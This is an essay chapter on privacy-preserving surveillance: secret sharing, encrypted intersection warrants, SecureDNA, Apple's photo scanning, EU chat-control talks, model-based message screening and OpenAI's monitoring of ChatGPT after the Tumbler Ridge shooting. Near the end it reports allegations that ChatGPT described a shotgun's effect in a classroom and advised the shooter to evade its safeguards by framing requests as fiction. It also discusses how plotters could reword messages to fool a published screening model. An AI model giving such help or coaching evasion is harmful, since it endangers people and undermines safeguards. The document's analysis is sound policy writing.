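Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that each party learns only what was agreed and can use it only as agreed. Trask and colleagues divide it into five components, which the bank robbery can illustrate.

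| Component | What it guarantees | In the search for the robber |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the data cannot read it | Computers compare the three logs while the phone numbers stay encrypted |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the answer to other data | The robber's number reveals nothing about the other phones |
| Input verification | The data really come from the stated source | The phone companies sign their logs, so nobody can slip in an enemy's number |
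| Output verification | The agreed computation is the one that ran | An auditor confirms that the program looked only for phones in all three logs |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | The FBI cannot add a log from a political rally without a court's consent |

Output privacy, which means limiting what the results reveal, is easy to overlook. A jealous officer could submit a fake log containing only his wife's number and compare it with the log from a tower beside a hotel. Even if the encryption worked perfectly, he would learn from the result whether she had been there. Checking where the logs came from would prevent this.

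Bundling is one of three problems that make such arrangements hard to achieve without new technology, and copying is another. Once the FBI has a readable copy of the logs, nothing technical stops it from keeping them or searching them for something else. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DukeMTMC, a public research dataset that included the faces of ordinary people. It was withdrawn after a controversy over its use, but copies stayed online and researchers went on publishing papers based on them. A promise to delete the bystanders' numbers would not fully solve this problem because, as HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* points out, Americans would have to trust every FBI agent to keep that promise.

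The FBI could let an inspector read the logs and check its work, but the inspector would then know as much as the FBI does, and somebody would have to watch the inspector. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. They think cryptography can often solve it, because an auditor can confirm that a program ran correctly without seeing the data. They think it can often solve the bundling problem too, but they accept that nobody can truly solve the copy problem, since anyone who learns a fact can repeat it.

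### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. One common method splits every number into random-looking pieces called shares.

Suppose a statistician wants to know the combined daily wage of two students, Mari, who earns €30, and Jaan, who earns €45. Three servers, each run by a different organisation, will do the sum. All the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 135 becomes 35.

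Mari's computer picks two random numbers, 62 and 81. It then works out the third number, 87, that makes the total end in 30, and sends one number to each server. Jaan's computer does the same with his wage. Each server adds the two numbers it has received and passes the result to the statistician, who adds the three results together.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total | Last two digits |
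|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mari's shares | 62 | 81 | 87 | 230 | 30 |
| Jaan's shares | 17 | 54 | 74 | 145 | 45 |
| Each server's sum | 79 | 35 | 61 | 175 | 75 |

The statistician gets the right answer, €75, but no server can work out either wage on its own. The first server holds one of Mari's shares, 62, which is equally consistent with every wage from 0 to 99. Two servers that pooled their shares still couldn't work out anything about her wage, but all three together could recover both wages.

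The answer can still reveal private information. If Jaan sees the total, he can subtract his own €45 and learn what Mari earns. This is a failure of output privacy, and better encryption would not fix it because the total would have to cover more people.

Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange messages, which they can disguise with more random numbers. Any computer program can be broken down into additions and multiplications, so in principle the servers could run any program on data that none of them can read. A long program, however, needs a great many messages.

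### One robber in three phone-tower logs

*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) describes a search that would have found the robber's phone without revealing the others. The court order for this search is called an intersection warrant because the search looks for the numbers that appear in all of the logs. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016), by the same three researchers, describes a faster version.

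The search relies on two kinds of encryption. With the first, called ElGamal, encrypting the same phone number twice gives two different results, so nobody can tell that a phone appears in two logs. With the second, called Pohlig-Hellman, the same number always gives the same result under the same keys. The search changes every entry from the first kind to the second without exposing the number in between:

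1. A central store holds the logs, with every phone number encrypted under the ElGamal keys of several government agencies, say three. Nobody can read a number without all three keys.
2. The agencies agree which logs to compare, and each creates a temporary Pohlig-Hellman key for this search.
3. The first agency removes its ElGamal layer from every entry, adds a Pohlig-Hellman layer and passes the entries on. The other two do the same in turn. Every entry always has at least one other agency's layer on it, so no agency can read it.
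4. Entries for the same phone now look identical in every log. The agencies count how many entries appear in all three logs, still without knowing whose they are.
5. If the count is as small as expected, the agencies together decrypt those entries and no others. If it is too large, any one of them can stop the search by deleting its temporary key.

The method works because the agencies can add and remove their layers of encryption in any order. Pohlig-Hellman encryption raises a number to a secret power, divides by a large prime and keeps the remainder. In a toy version, the prime is 23 and a phone's number is 5. An agency whose secret power is 3 turns 5 into 125, which leaves 10. A second agency, whose secret power is 7, turns 10 into 14. If the second agency goes first, 5 becomes 17 and then 14 again. A phone whose number is 6 ends up as 4 in either order, so the agencies can tell the two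 phones apart without knowing either number. Real systems use primes with hundreds of digits, which makes it infeasible to work out the secret powers.

With 150,000 entries, about as many as in the FBI's case, the 2014 version took 116.2 minutes. The 2016 version processed many entries at once on better hardware and took 10.5 minutes. Either would be fast enough for an investigation that lasts days.

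Counting the matches before decrypting them is a valuable safeguard because some searches are much less precise than this one was. Suppose each log contained 50,000 of a city's million phones and people moved around independently. About 125 phones would appear in all three logs by chance (1,000,000 × 0.05³). The agencies would see this count before they learned any phone numbers, and they could wait for a fourth log, which would cut the expected number of chance matches to about six. The remaining phones might still belong to delivery drivers, so a match would justify investigation but not prove guilt.

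### Following a chain of calls

Segal and colleagues also designed an encrypted version of the three-step search that the NSA ran on its phone records. In their version, the phone companies keep their own records and the government never builds a central database of calls. The warrant names a target, a maximum number of steps and a cap on how many contacts a phone may have before the search stops going through it. Without the cap, a suspect who ordered a pizza would be linked to everyone else who had called the restaurant.

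If everyone has 30 contacts, a three-step search reaches about 27,000 people. The agencies would receive their phone numbers in encrypted form and could then run an intersection search, for example to find anyone who was also near a bombing. Very few people would be in both sets, and the agencies would decrypt only their numbers. Each company would see which of its customers' numbers it had handed over, so someone outside government would have a record of how widely the agencies are searching.

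The researchers tested the method on a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, treating its connections as phone calls. A search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took less than two minutes.

### Who holds the keys?

To make these guarantees, Segal and colleagues assume that everyone follows the agreed steps, though participants may try to learn what they can from the data they handle. They also assume that the agencies do not all conspire and that no phone company conspires with an agency. They suggest three agencies, one for each branch of government. An official who broke the rules might be able to alter the data to incriminate somebody. Extra cryptographic proofs that each step was done correctly might prevent this, but the researchers left that for future work.

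They argue that if all the agencies did conspire, the public would be no worse off than it is now, when the government does not meaningfully hold its own surveillance to account. This is reasonable for a single search but not for years of stored logs of everyone's movements. A later government that controlled all three agencies could decrypt the whole archive, which is the turnkey danger again. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could also break ElGamal encryption without any keys. Encrypted records therefore still need a retention limit.

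The independence of the key holders matters more than their number. Three agencies whose heads all answer to the same president would provide much less protection than an agency, a court and an opposition-led committee of parliament.

### Estonian tax records

No police force appears to have adopted intersection warrants, so the best practical evidence comes from other fields. In 2015 Estonian researchers wanted to know whether IT students were failing to graduate because they had taken jobs. To find out, they had to link education records to tax records, which Estonian law keeps secret.

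*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how secret sharing was used to analyse tax and education records. The Ministry of Education and the tax board split their records into shares before sending them. The state information system authority, the finance ministry's computing centre and Cybernetica, the company that developed the software, each ran a server. The servers processed about 10.5 million tax records and 620,000 education records, and the statisticians saw only summary results. The statisticians found that undergraduates in information technology did not work more than other undergraduates.

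The usual way of protecting such data would have given less accurate results. In a parallel study, the statisticians grouped students with similar records and left out any group of fewer than three people. This removed 10 to 30% of the sample, disproportionately students with unusual records.

Preparing the encrypted data took about 385 hours of computing. An analyst who cannot see the data also finds it hard to notice mistakes. One error made most students look as if they had no income, and correcting it took six days of computing. The analyst then ran the old version of the program by accident, which added another eight days. Another mistake came to light late, and some charts are missing because the three organisations kept to the agreed deadline and took the system offline before the statisticians could correct them.

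The project still required trust in two places. The education ministry sent the tax board a list of student identity numbers outside the encrypted system, because securing that step would have made a difficult project harder. The finance ministry's experts reviewed the program's code but did not know enough cryptography to judge the mathematics, so they relied on other researchers' review of it. Most governments and nearly all citizens would also have to rely on outside experts.

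Estonia's data protection regulator concluded that the encrypted analysis did not count as processing personal data. This makes sense for a study that produces only averages, but it would be a dangerous precedent for policing, where the purpose of a search is to name somebody. According to a later legal analysis, the regulator was right about this study, but each new study would need its own check to make sure it did not publish information about individuals.

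Cybernetica's *Sharemind powers pairing sensitive data in new CentAR study* describes a later project of this kind, which used the software to study pupils with special educational needs by joining tax and education records.

### Screening orders for DNA

SecureDNA is closer to surveillance because it checks individual DNA orders for signs of danger. Laboratories that make DNA to order don't want to supply the material for a dangerous virus. But their customers' orders may be trade secrets, and a complete list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker.

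SecureDNA, which a foundation launched in late 2022, checks DNA orders for hazards while keeping both the orders and the list of hazards secret. It scrambles each order using a key split among several servers, then compares the result with a list of hazards scrambled in the same way. The laboratory learns whether the order contains a match, but the people running the servers do not learn what the customer ordered. The service is free and works in nearly real time. Its developers have tried it on 67 million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from providers in the United States, Europe and China.

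Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, examined the software that implements the system's cryptography. They did not break the cryptography itself, but they found weaknesses in how parts of the system identified each other, and a later version fixed the main one. A proof that a method is secure does not cover mistakes in the program that implements it. An intelligence agency that built its own system in secret would not have outsiders to find such mistakes.

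DNA screening is a good use of this technology because, like the controls on dangerous materials that Bostrom recommends, it covers one kind of product and not people's whole lives. This narrow scope has little to do with cryptography. The few legitimate customers who need a dangerous sequence can apply for an exemption.

### What do these methods cost?

Encrypted searches take much more computing time than unencrypted ones, but they are often still cheap to run. In the call-chain tests, the phone companies' computers used an average of 58 milliseconds of processor time for each number they returned. At that rate, a search that returned 150,000 numbers would need about 2.4 hours of processor time, spread over several machines. The same searches without encryption never needed more than ten seconds. But renting a processor for 2.4 hours costs well under a dollar, so cost does not justify running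 this kind of search on unencrypted data.

Staff time and preparation are usually the larger expense. The Estonian team spent months explaining the method to lawyers and officials, and the servers needed about 25 restarts, each of which could take a working day because three organisations had to cooperate. For police searches, phone companies would also have to format and encrypt their records in advance for each kind of search. Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, report the objection that no government would pay for a system that can do only one or two things. They reply that police should start with set intersection, because they already use it routinely and efficient encrypted methods exist.

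Running a language model this way is far harder, because the model performs billions of multiplications for every word. In 2023 a research system called PUMA needed about five minutes to produce one token from a fairly small model. Newer systems are faster but still poorly suited to reading a whole country's messages. The main alternative is to let a model read the messages inside a protected area of a chip, which requires trusting the chip and the model.

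The narrowness of encrypted searches also protects people. Unlike the operator of a language model, an official who controls an intersection search can only search for numbers that appear in several logs, and needs the other key holders' help to get the result.

### Apple's plan to scan photos on phones

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find images of child sexual abuse on its customers' iPhones. It used some of the same cryptography as the searches above, and the reaction to it shows problems that this cryptography does not solve.

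Child-protection organisations would supply a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. These fingerprints, called perceptual hashes, stay the same when somebody resizes or compresses a picture. Before a photo went to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, the phone would compute its fingerprint and compare it with an encrypted copy of the list. The phone could not tell whether there was a match, but it would attach an encrypted record of the result to the photo. Apple could read these records only after an account had reached about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then check the images before reporting anyone.

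This design was impressive by the standards of structured transparency, since Apple would learn nothing about the photos of almost all its customers. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year, which would make the base-rate problem negligible even with a billion accounts. But that figure assumed nobody was trying to fool the system. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the fingerprinting software from iPhones and made a picture with the same fingerprint as an unrelated photo.

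In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen security experts, including Schneier, argued that scanning on people's own devices creates serious risks for everyone while giving the police limited help, since criminals could alter their images or use other software. Their most important point was that such a system could easily be expanded. Only policy would limit it to abuse images, and a software update could let it scan text or sound. Since the scanning software would already be on people's devices, a government would only have to demand that it search for more material.

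Apple promised to refuse such demands. It also said that it would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations in different countries, and would publish a code that let customers confirm that every iPhone had the same list. These were real safeguards, but the code would not show customers what was on the list. If two governments each pressed an organisation to include a protest poster, the system would expose the people who had it while protecting everyone else's privacy.

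More cryptography could help a little. Phones could accept only lists signed by several independent groups, and Apple could prove that a particular picture was not on the list. But somebody would have to choose the groups, and people could ask for this proof only for pictures they already suspected were on the list. Adding a poster to Apple's list could send people to prison, whereas adding a harmless sequence to SecureDNA's list, which is also secret, would at worst delay some research.

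Abuse images record terrible crimes against real children, and end-to-end encryption hides them from the companies that used to find them. Supporters of scanning can also fairly point out that email and social media companies have searched their own servers for known abuse images for years, and that in democracies this has not led to searches for political posters. That record is evidence against the idea that every list inevitably grows. But it mostly concerns data that customers had already handed over, and Apple sells phones in countries whose governments jail people for what they share. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

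### The European dispute over scanning

The European Union has argued over similar scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online. Mondaq's *Chat Control*, named after the critics' term for the proposal, explains that authorities could have ordered messaging services to scan for abuse images and for adults grooming children. Orders could last up to 24 months for images and 12 months for grooming. They could also cover end-to-end encrypted services, which in practice would have had to scan messages on the phone.

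The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude encrypted messages from scanning. The member states could not agree, and in November 2025 they dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said the new text would still pressure companies by rewarding those that scanned "voluntarily" and penalising those that did not.

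Meanwhile, a temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning expired on 3 April 2026. In July the member states agreed to restore it until April 2028 and accepted Parliament's restrictions. According to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, companies can again scan services such as Gmail and Instagram, but not end-to-end encrypted messages. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* says the exclusion also covers messages that the phone is about to encrypt, so companies cannot scan them on the device first. A human must confirm suspected grooming or a previously unknown image before the company reports it.

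The permanent law is still unsettled. Meister describes the main dispute as whether companies may choose to scan all their users or must scan only those under suspicion (*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, 2026). A sixth round of talks ended on 29 September without agreement on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). In late November Parliament still insisted on targeted scanning with a judge's approval, but the Commission and the member states disagreed. There was apparently talk of going around Parliament's negotiators (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026).

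Parliament wants a judge to decide whose messages a company searches, while the member states would let the company search everyone's. Better cryptography could make either system leak less information, but it would not resolve these disagreements, because none of them is about how well the encryption works.

### Who decides what to search for?

The same objection applies less strongly to intersection warrants. A judge who approves a search for phones near three robbed banks could also approve one for phones at three opposition rallies, and the encryption would work equally well for both. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are morally neutral, and that anyone who speaks of an ideal flow of information has to say who it is ideal for.

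Feigenbaum and Ford discuss several ways the political safeguards could fail. A court could set the limit on matches so high that the agencies could decrypt every number in the logs. Officials could misrepresent the research by telling parliament that all mass surveillance is now harmless because cryptographers can find one phone in three logs without exposing the rest. If police come to depend on encrypted call records, they may resist a future phone network that would not create such records.

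The two researchers consider these concerns reasonable but answer that agencies will collect the data anyway, mostly in readable form, because voters want criminals caught. In return for the technology, they would require governments to search under public rules, use software that outside experts can inspect, limit each warrant, publish statistics and eventually notify the people targeted.

Their argument is convincing where police already obtain readable records in bulk, as they did from the phone towers, because encryption then takes away access they have now. It is much weaker where encryption would make a new search acceptable. When Apple announced its plan, nobody was searching the photos on people's phones before they were uploaded, so even a very private search would have added to what a government could demand.

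## Could an AI read everything, report only threats and forget the rest?

An encrypted search can find a phone that was near three banks, but it cannot tell a bomb plot from a film script. A language model often can, so a bolder design would have a model read everyone's messages, report only the few that reveal a real danger and keep nothing else.

There is a good case for such a system. A government that now stores messages for five years would store almost none, and no officer could browse a stranger's love letters. The model would apply the same test to a minister's mailbox as to a refugee's. Unlike targeted surveillance, it could also notice someone nobody had suspected who has bought the ingredients for a bomb and is asking when a station is busiest. Almost nobody else would hear from the state about their messages. But all of this depends on the system reporting only the agreed threats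 and deleting everything else, and on outsiders being able to check that it does both.

### A model in place of a trusted friend

Suppose two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will name a figure. They could both whisper to a discreet friend, who announces the winner. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose giving the friend's job to a language model, inside what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The millionaires agree in advance on four things:

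- the model
- the prompt, which asks whether A is bigger than B
- a limit on inputs, such as whole numbers only
- a limit on outputs, which here can only be "first" or "second"

The environment has to meet three conditions. The model must be stateless, keeping nothing from one use to the next, so that it cannot leak the figures later or treat anyone differently because of an earlier visit. Data must enter and leave only by agreed routes, and users need a way to check that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be good enough at the task and aligned with what its users expect.

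The researchers, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, sketch an extreme version. Engineers build a published model into a chip and X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprint. They give it only memory that they can wipe, and put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The chip can answer only with a number from one to ten, so it can leak hardly any of the secrets it is given.

In the proposed example closest to surveillance, a landlord worries about damage to a business property. At the end of each day, a model reviews the camera recordings and can output only "YES" if the space is severely damaged, or "NO" if it isn't. The landlord never watches the tenant's customers. A police force could use the same design on a whole country. But the tenant agreed to the model's prompt and can move out, while citizens would have to live with whatever prompt their government chose.

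### What the design gives up compared with cryptography

Privacy in a Trusted Capable Model Environment depends on the model and the hardware behaving as expected. Shumailov and colleagues accept that this is a weaker guarantee than secure multiparty computation gives, which depends on mathematics and on the servers not colluding. They think part of the weakness is permanent, because nobody can write "planning an attack" as an exact mathematical function and then prove that a model computes it correctly. But the design can handle letters, video and other messy material that no practical cryptographic method can.

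Cryptography is still the better choice for small, well-defined calculations. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check whether a network had been correctly coloured with three colours, so that no two linked points matched. Over a thousand networks, it was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. Models have improved enormously since then, but an ordinary program does this perfectly with very little computation. The model did better when it wrote such a program instead of checking the colours itself. A sensible system would use a language model only for the part of the job that requires understanding.

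When they wrote, nobody sold hardware that met all their conditions. The Nvidia chips that ran large models, the H100 and H200, could not guarantee confidentiality in memory or statelessness, so an operator would have had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on again to clear it. If a restart took one minute, clearing a machine once a day for each of 16.4 million people would keep about 11,400 machines restarting around the clock. Handling people in batches would require far fewer restarts, but one person's messages could then influence the answer about the next.

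A harder problem is that outsiders can fully check a model only if its operator publishes the model and the code around it. A plotter can then download a copy and reword a message until the copy answers "NO". The most dangerous people are probably the ones who would make this effort. A secret model would be harder to fool, but citizens would have to take the agency's word for what it does. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which a public model inspects private code and reports whether it breaks the users' conditions, though they call this only a "soft guarantee".

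### How can a machine prove that it has forgotten?

A person's promise to forget is worth little, because nobody can check it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, use game theory to work out what would change if such promises were credible. Game theorists normally assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun add an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. In the model, a player who takes the pill can no longer tell certain situations apart, and so has to act the same way in all of them. The player cannot recover the memory, and everyone else sees the player take the pill.

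In one of their examples, the same customer visits a shop on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days, and is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to a dollar. On the second day, a shopkeeper who remembers will charge 60 cents to anyone who bought on the first day and 30 cents to anyone who didn't. Customers expect this, so the shopkeeper can charge only 30 cents on the first day, and only customers who value the item at 60 cents or more will buy it then. These customers, 40% of the total, pay 90 cents over the two days. Another 30% wait and pay 30 cents on the second day. The shopkeeper takes an average of 45 cents per customer. A shopkeeper who forgets charges 50 cents each day, sells to half the customers both times and takes an average of 50 cents per customer.

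The customer who hides an interest in the product, like the reader who avoided Wikipedia's terrorism articles in 2013, holds back because somebody might use the information later. A state that could prove it forgets might therefore cause less of a chilling effect, though only among people who understood and believed the proof. But while the shopkeeper earns more by forgetting, officials have little reason to delete anything, as with the five-year limit, so Parliament would have to require them to do it.

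In practice, the nearest thing to the pill is a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a chip that hides a computation from the machine's owner and can prove which program is running. A surveillance system could use it like this:

1. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the model, prompt and rules loaded into it, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in.
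2. A phone company checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a published one.
3. If they match, the company encrypts its customers' messages so that only the protected area can open them.
4. The model reads the messages there and releases only the permitted answer.
5. The program erases the messages and everything it worked out from them.

Changing one word of the prompt would change the fingerprint, so the phone company would notice that the agency was asking a new question. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, by no more than 7%. Those tests measured only speed, and the gaps in confidentiality that Shumailov and colleagues describe remain.

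Researchers have extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by timing a chip's memory access, watching which parts of memory a program uses, and exploiting the way chips run instructions ahead of time. An agency that owned the machines would be ideally placed to carry out such an attack. Everyone also relies on the manufacturer's keys, so the manufacturer could compromise the system, or a government could force it to.

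A simpler way to cheat is to keep a copy somewhere else. The proof of deletion covers only the messages inside the protected area. If the agency taps a cable and copies the traffic before passing it to the chip, it still has everything after the chip deletes the messages. The guarantee therefore works only if messages reach the agency already encrypted so that only the chip can read them. End-to-end encrypted messages would pose another problem because the phone company cannot read them either, and scanning them on the phone would restart the dispute over Apple's plan.

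### How much could an abuser seize?

Suppose a hostile government, or a thief, takes over the system's storage overnight. The amount of data it gets equals the daily intake multiplied by the number of days kept. At the 10,000 words per person per day assumed earlier for a country of 16.4 million, the totals are:

| Messages kept for | Words per person | Words for the whole country |
|---|---|---|
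| One hour | About 420 | 6.8 billion |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 4.9 trillion |
| Five years | 18.3 million | 299 trillion |

Thirty days of messages is 720 times as much as an hour's worth, and five years of messages is about 61 times as much as 30 days' worth. One person's messages would fill three novels in a month and more than 180 in five years.

The harm does not grow in exact proportion to how long messages are kept. The last 30 days may be the most useful part of the archive to a new dictator, because they show who is organising resistance now, while older messages date from before people knew to be careful. A short retention period also does not protect future messages, which someone who seizes a working system will keep receiving unless the phone companies notice and stop sending them.

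### One bit is enough for persecution

Suppose the new government leaves every privacy protection in place and changes only the question the model answers, to "Is this person a dissident?" The model still reads messages inside the protected area and deletes them at once, and no human sees them. It gives one answer for each person, yes or no.

For 16.4 million people, the answers take up about two megabytes, less than many phone photographs. That file would be more useful for making arrests than the Stasi's vast paper archive. The model's mistakes would protect hardly anyone, because a government that wants to frighten people can tolerate far more false alarms than a detective can. Limits on what a government may ask the model therefore matter at least as much as limits on what it may store.

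A fixed prompt helps, since altering it changes the published fingerprint. But the meaning of a prompt can change while its words stay the same. If the model looks for supporters of "banned organisations", a government can use it against the opposition by banning a party. A prompt that describes actions, such as assembling a device to kill people, is safer than one that refers to a list ministers can update.

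Limiting how many people the system may name would also help, because there are far more dissidents than bombers. If 2% of the population, or 328,000 people, opposed the government and the system could name only 100 people a month, naming them all would take 273 years. But 100 names a month would be enough to arrest the opposition's leaders.

### Rules for a system that reads everything

A trustworthy system would need rules for every stage, from choosing the question to dealing with people who are wrongly accused. Each of these nine rules prevents one kind of harm but leaves another possible.

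| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A short, public list of threats | Officials secretly searching for protesters or petty offenders | A parliament can vote for an unjust list |
| Immediate deletion of whatever the model does not flag | Theft of the archive, or its use by a later regime | Seizure of the running system |
| Minimal output, with a cap on the number of flags | Gossip, blackmail and detailed profiles | Being flagged can itself ruin somebody |
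| A judge's approval before anyone learns a name | Police fishing for suspects | A judge who approves everything |
| No other use of the results | The spread to tax, immigration or divorce cases | Misuse that nobody notices |
| A verifiable, unchanged model | Secret changes to the question | Faults that were there from the start |
| Published error counts | Officials hiding that the system does not work | Plots that it missed and nobody discovered |
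| Notice and redress | Wrongful suspicion that lasts for years | Harm done before the appeal |
| An expiry date | A programme that outlives its reason | Routine renewal |

Some of these rules conflict. After an attack, investigators would want to know whether the model had read the attacker's messages and not reported them. If the system had deleted the messages, nobody could find out, so the published counts would include false alarms but very few misses. Testing the model on staged plots, perhaps acted out by volunteers, would only partly fill this gap.

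Immediate deletion also makes slow plots harder to find. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes work on risks that emerge only over time. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, the AI safety researcher Fazl Barez argues that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist, a scientist and a murderer from single statements, and that a credible threat shows up only in behaviour across several sessions. A model that read each day's messages separately and retained nothing would miss such a pattern. The protected area could instead hold everyone's messages for 30 days, unreadable to any human, and then erase them. But this would put 720 times as much data at risk as keeping them for an hour.

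If the AI reports only a "yes", a judge can't assess whether it is right. The judge would need to see the passages that led to the flag, with the names removed. The re-identification experiments showed that such passages might still identify the person, so they should go to the judge and not to the police. The court would also have to keep them until any appeal was over, or a wrongly flagged person would have no evidence to challenge.

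If Parliament can adopt only some of these rules, it should prioritize the public list, the verifiable model and immediate deletion. These three limit what officials can do, while the others mostly rely on officials behaving well or on someone catching them when they do not.

### How AI companies already scan conversations

AI companies' monitoring of their own users is the nearest existing case. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools, including language models, look for signs of violence and other misuse in ChatGPT conversations. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. The company tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal a ban.

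This is much less than a state reading everyone's mail, since people choose to use ChatGPT and the company cannot arrest them. But it still produces a lot of reports. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports that the company sent to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, and 146 government requests for the content of users' data.

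OpenAI's description of the process gives no limit on how long it keeps flagged conversations. The company banned a user in June 2025 and gave her logs to the police only after she committed a mass shooting in February 2026, so it must have kept some flagged conversations for at least eight months.

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, differs in that it looks for patterns rather than people. A model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, and staff see descriptions of the groups, with very small groups left out. Clio can reveal that many accounts are running the same scam. Leaving out very small groups protects privacy, but it also means Clio would probably miss a lone attacker.

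### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, and five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school.

OpenAI's software had flagged Van Rootselaar's account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that staff had reviewed and banned the account, but had not found the credible and imminent planning that would have justified telling the police. Van Rootselaar also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

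British Columbia, which is suing the company, gives a more damaging account. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers considered her a credible risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leaders overruled them. No court has yet decided whether this is true. Altman, the chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

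In either version of events, the software found the right person and people decided not to report her. That decision looks terrible now, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 and led to no violence. The company's reasons for caution were sensible. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported that OpenAI said unannounced police visits can distress people and referrals raise privacy concerns.

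A referral might not have prevented the attack either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that the police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home but later returned them.

ChatGPT's behaviour may have mattered too. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the Tumbler Ridge shooter how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting requests as fiction. The Mother Jones article does not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If it is accurate, OpenAI could have made the attack harder by training the model to refuse, without reporting anybody. The company has since announced limits of this kind.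 According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on seriously harming another person.

After the shooting, all the pressure on OpenAI was to report more. The company had already made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that it would now refer to the police the account it banned in June 2025. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the police should see them. Solomon could not have asked for this if OpenAI had deleted the conversations its reviewers had cleared. Deleting them would have protected many harmless users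 and perhaps one or two dangerous ones.

### More than 200 referrals to the police

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it did not disclose how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

The number is small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If it had 500 million, OpenAI referred about one in 2.5 million. Even if every referral had been a mistake, the false-alarm rate would be far lower than most in the earlier base-rate table. But this rate leaves out the people whose conversations staff read and then dismissed, who probably account for most of the privacy that innocent users lose. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't listed the figures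 it will contain. It should include the number of conversations that staff opened.

OpenAI cites two cases in which referrals turned out very differently. In Florida, a man described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and a court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning guns, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report based on the German newspaper Bild. If the report is accurate, the scanning may well have saved her life.

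In Brazil, the police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. The police had found four bottles of suspicious substances at his home, but prosecutors had not charged him, because Brazilian law does not usually punish preparation alone, according to LBCI's *عرضتُ 50 ألفاً ليقتله*. His lawyer says that he was fantasising.

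OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Specialists quoted in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stress that it is important to examine the whole exchange. They are right, because a sentence can mean something quite different if the chatbot has just suggested writing a thriller. A system that reports threats with as little output as possible could easily leave out the same context, which is another reason to let a judge see it.

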